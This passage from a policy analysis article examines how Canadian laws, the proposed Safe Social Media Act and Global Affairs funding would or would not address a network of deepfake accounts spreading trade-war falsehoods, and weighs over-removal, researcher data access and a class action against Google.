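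The deepfake offence applies outside Canada, so it could in principle be used against operators in Asia, but investigators would first have to identify them. A Government of Canada backgrounder on the bill as introduced describes powers that could help. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the law, would be able to order people to preserve or hand over documents without going to court first, and to share information with foreign partners. An individual could face an administrative penalty of up to $25,000, compared with $1,500 before, and the limit for an organisation would be $100,000 instead of $5,000. But the Commissioner would need a suspected election offence to investigate, and most of the network's videos do not seem to involve one.

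### The Safe Social Media Act

The social media bill would regulate platforms directly, but it was not yet law at its latest reported stage. On 16 November it was in committee, where members of Parliament examine a bill and can still change its wording.

As introduced, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and give platforms duties concerning "harmful content". It would cover social media services above a certain number of users, which the government would set by regulation. TikTok and Instagram are very likely large enough to be covered.

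The bill defines harmful content as seven types of material:

- intimate images shared without consent
- sexual material involving children, or material that harms survivors of such abuse again
- encouragement of self-harm, suicide or disordered eating among children
- bullying of children
- material likely to stir up hatred
- incitement to violence
- terrorist or violent extremist material

The list does not include political falsehoods or non-sexual deepfakes of adults. The closest category is hatred, which requires content to express detestation or vilification on a ground such as national or ethnic origin. A video that vilified Americans as a people might qualify, but one that invented a threat from the US president or accused Ottawa of wrecking the economy would not.

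This limits what the bill could have done about the network:

Platforms would not have to search for harmful content, except that regulations could require them to use technology to block uploads of child sexual abuse material.

A platform would have to block content in Canada within 24 hours of finding it or receiving a credible complaint, but only if the content appeared to be an intimate image shared without consent or sexual material involving children. Hetherington could complain about a sexual deepfake of herself to the platform and then to the Commission, which could order the platform to block it. She would have no such right if the deepfake showed her discussing tariffs.

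Platforms would have to take "adequate measures", as far as is reasonable, to label AI-generated or AI-altered content that meets criteria set by regulation. This duty does not depend on the seven types of harmful content, so it could cover the whole network. The government has yet to write the criteria, which would determine whether the duty covered lip-sync deepfakes.

TikTok labelled almost none of the network's lip-sync deepfakes, but that would not automatically put it in breach, because the law requires adequate measures rather than perfect labelling. The Commission would have to consider how well the measures work, how often they wrongly label genuine videos, what is technically feasible, and the company's size and resources. TikTok could argue that redrawn mouths are hard to detect, and the Commission could reply that the looped footage was easier to spot.

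The bill has a separate labelling rule for types of harmful content that automated programs have spread widely enough to make more prominent. For the rule to cover the one story that 129 accounts posted, the story would have to be one of those types, and someone would have to show that software, not people with a shared script, had posted the videos.

Even if the bill had been in force in August, it would have worked too slowly to stop this network. Platforms would have to publish digital safety plans that describe their labelling measures and how effective they are. The Commission could then audit a service, order it to comply and penalise it if it did not, according to the Government of Canada's summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The maximum penalty would be the greater of $10 million and 3 per cent of gross global revenue, Western Standard reports. The threat of such a large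 penalty might persuade TikTok to improve its detection over a year or two, but it would not get an account removed within a week.

The bill would also do little to preserve evidence about the operators. A platform that blocks content for inciting violence or promoting terrorism would have to keep it and the related data for a year. The bill has no such requirement for a political deepfake network, so a company might delete an account and later lose the records that could show who ran it.

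### Money for the Global Affairs unit

The unit Serapio mentions is the Rapid Response Mechanism at Global Affairs Canada. It looks for foreign activity online that could harm Canadian interests, and it works with other departments and countries. The government has promised it $31.5 million over five years.

Only part of that funding is an increase, because an earlier grant of $13.4 million over five years was about to end, as Wark notes in *Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*. Average funding therefore rises from about $2.7 million a year to $6.3 million.

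The funding does not require TikTok or Meta to do anything. The unit can look for networks and warn others about them, but the funding announcement gives it no power to order takedowns. There is no public evidence that the unit noticed this network before the McGill researchers did.

It is also unclear whether the unit's remit covers the network. The Government of Canada's *Protecting Canada’s general elections* describes the unit's work as monitoring for "foreign state-sponsored disinformation", and nobody has shown that a state was behind these accounts. The funding announcement uses the broader phrase "foreign information threats", which would cover a private operator in Asia whose videos set Canadians against one another. The broader definition is more practical, because investigators often cannot tell whether a state is involved until they have finished investigating.

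A separate panel of senior officials can warn the public about foreign interference, but it meets during federal election campaigns. It issued no warnings in 2019, 2021 or 2025. Its rules do not provide for it to meet for a provincial election or referendum, or for a trade dispute.

Wark, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, wrote about the package in the spring, so his criticism does not concern this network. He found that the government had acted on only eight of the 24 recommendations that a public inquiry into foreign interference had wanted adopted quickly. It had not yet created the recommended agency to gather intelligence from public information. That omission looks more important after the McGill report, since the researchers found all 293 accounts using such information.

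The best reply to Wark is that a university group had already identified the accounts, without the risks of a government agency monitoring political speech. But a university group chooses its own projects and depends on grants, and nobody was required to look for such accounts in August, when the network was small.

The table summarises what the three measures would have required of TikTok and Meta. It treats the social media bill as if it had already been in force in the form introduced in June.

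| Measure | Status in mid-November | Find the accounts | Label the videos | Remove the videos | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and Free Elections Act | Law since 18 June | No | No | No | None |
| Safe Social Media Act | In committee | No | Probably, if regulations covered lip-sync deepfakes | No | None for labels |
| Funding for the Global Affairs unit | Announced in March | No, though the unit could look for them | No | No | None |

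### Whether tougher rules would remove too much

Critics of the social media bill worry that platforms will take down lawful speech to avoid trouble. The Justice Centre (2026), a Calgary-based legal group, supports the aim of protecting children but argues that vague duties to reduce harmful content "will incentivize over-censorship". It also objects to the new Commission's powers and to age checks that would affect millions of adults. In *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026), the digital rights group OpenMedia considers some measures overdue and others serious mistakes, and warns that the bill could extend to cloud storage, gaming and message boards.

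Supporters can point to safeguards in the text. Platforms do not have to search for harmful content or adopt measures that unreasonably limit expression. When the Commission judges labels, it must count genuine videos labelled by mistake as well as fakes left unlabelled.

Those safeguards are weaker than they look, because the clause on expression doesn't forbid excessive removal, even though the bill doesn't require it. Some companies will probably err on the side of removal, since leaving up too much could bring a penalty of 3 per cent of global revenue, while removing too much would mostly annoy users.

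The objection has less force against the bill's labelling duty, which is the most relevant part here. A label leaves the video online, so a mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal. *Everything at Once*, a commentary on the bill, accordingly describes the duty as a useful step towards transparency.

Over-removal would become a bigger danger if Parliament responded to the network by adding political falsehoods to the list of harmful content, because platforms would then have to judge claims about a trade dispute to which the Canadian government is a party. A narrower rule could avoid that problem by banning realistic fakes that show a real person, without their consent, saying something they never said. Moderators could enforce it without judging claims about tariffs, since they would need to know only whether Hetherington gave the speech. The rule would protect creators even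 from fakes whose claims happened to be true, and people could still make the same argument in their own voices.

### Access to platform data

Steel and colleagues had only public data, so they could not see who ran the accounts or which users TikTok recommended them to. If researchers had a legal right to data, such work would depend less on what the companies choose to display.

The social media bill would partly address this. It includes a process for accredited researchers to use certain platform data while protecting privacy, according to To Do Canada, a Canadian news and lifestyle site. Platforms would also have to give the Commission an inventory of the data behind much of their safety plans, including what they report about labelling, but they could leave the inventory out of the published plans.

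TikTok could answer several open questions about this network without identifying any user. It could publish totals showing how many different people watched the videos, how many of them were in Canada, what share of plays came from recommendations and how many of the 257 accounts it removed.

Privacy is the strongest argument against giving researchers wider access to platform data. The records most likely to identify the operators are logins, devices and payments, and platforms hold the same kinds of records on every ordinary user. A leak could expose people who criticise governments or post anonymously for their own safety. A scheme that protected privacy would therefore probably exclude these records, and researchers still could not name the operators. Police or election investigators acting under legal supervision are better suited to that task.

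The researchers found the network without special access, as companies could also point out, but only after it had been posting for months, and they traced it through carelessly copied captions and typing errors. Operators who varied their text would be much harder to find from public pages alone. A slower official process shouldn't replace the collection of public data, because researchers who had to apply for accreditation and wait for a reply in late October might not have published by 12 November.

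### Business models and closer cooperation

Mohit Rajhans, a media and technology commentator, was more pessimistic, telling Serapio that deepfakes are now so easy to make that people don't need an agenda and might produce them "out of pure boredom". That is a fair warning about single videos, but it is less convincing as an explanation of this network because someone kept adding accounts for three months and reached more than 100 videos a day. This suggests some kind of plan, even if nobody knows what it was.

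He also blames the business model of social media companies. Legitimate businesses and people who make harmful content use the same AI technology, so companies that profit from the first group are reluctant to restrict it for the second. This helps explain why platforms promote AI tools faster than they learn to recognise what those tools produce.

TikTok could remove people who used strangers' faces without consent and still keep its AI tools and leave legitimate advertisers alone. The operators may also have made their videos with another company's software, in which case restricting TikTok's own tools would not have stopped them. The cost of finding fakes may be the more relevant commercial pressure, because a company pays for investigators and detection software, while people outside the company bear most of the harm from the fakes it misses.

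As a short-term remedy, Rajhans proposes that governments and platforms share much more information. With "surveillance technology" around such activity, he said, "you will start to find the people that you can hold accountable". TikTok and Meta each held records for one part of the network, the McGill researchers had found the pattern that linked the parts, and the Global Affairs unit may have intelligence that none of the others could see. By sharing this information, they would have had a better chance of tracing the operators than any of them had alone.

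A government could also use the same channel to ask for criticism to be removed. That risk is real here because many of the videos attacked Canada's own government, and real Canadians make similar complaints. Officials could reduce it by passing on evidence about who controls accounts and leaving judgments about opinions to others, by publishing the number of requests they make, and by getting a court order before they obtain anyone's private records. Even if officials identified an operator, a trial might not follow. Canada would need help from the country where the operators live, and most of what they did may not be a crime there or in Canada.

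### Whether the videos changed opinions

Nobody appears to have published evidence on whether the videos changed what Canadians think, but there are good reasons to doubt that they changed many minds. A play may last only a few seconds, the network's videos did not all promote the same position, and Canadians were already hearing about the trade war from many other sources. Some viewers may also have been angry about tariffs before they watched.

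The videos could have done harm even if they changed no votes. Someone who believes that Canada has cancelled $8 billion in defence contracts is wrong about an important fact, whatever party they support. Bennett had to deal with words he never said, whether or not they persuaded anyone. The case for protecting creators is stronger than the case for regulating political influence, because researchers can demonstrate impersonation by comparing two videos, while the effect on public opinion may never be known.

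### The class action against Google

Lawsuits are another way to put pressure on platforms. A court has authorised a class action against Google over deepfakes of Mark Carney, according to a TVA Nouvelles story of 20 November listed in White's newsletter. Authorisation means the court found the claim arguable and let it go ahead on behalf of a group of people. In authorising the case, the court did not decide whether Google broke the law or owes anyone money.

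The case suggests that a platform company can face a serious claim over deepfakes in Canada before Parliament passes a law on them. How much the case could help the creators in the trade-war videos depends on what Google is accused of. If the deepfakes were paid advertisements, Google may have earned money from them and had a chance to review them before they ran. The trade-war videos were apparently ordinary posts, which would make it harder to hold TikTok or Meta responsible.

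The people suing may also have suffered a loss that is easier to measure. Someone who lost money to a fake Carney endorsement can put a figure on the damage, but a viewer who believed a false story about tariffs usually can't. A creator would have a better claim than a viewer, especially if they had reported a deepfake and the platform had left it up. It is not known whether any creator in this network did so.
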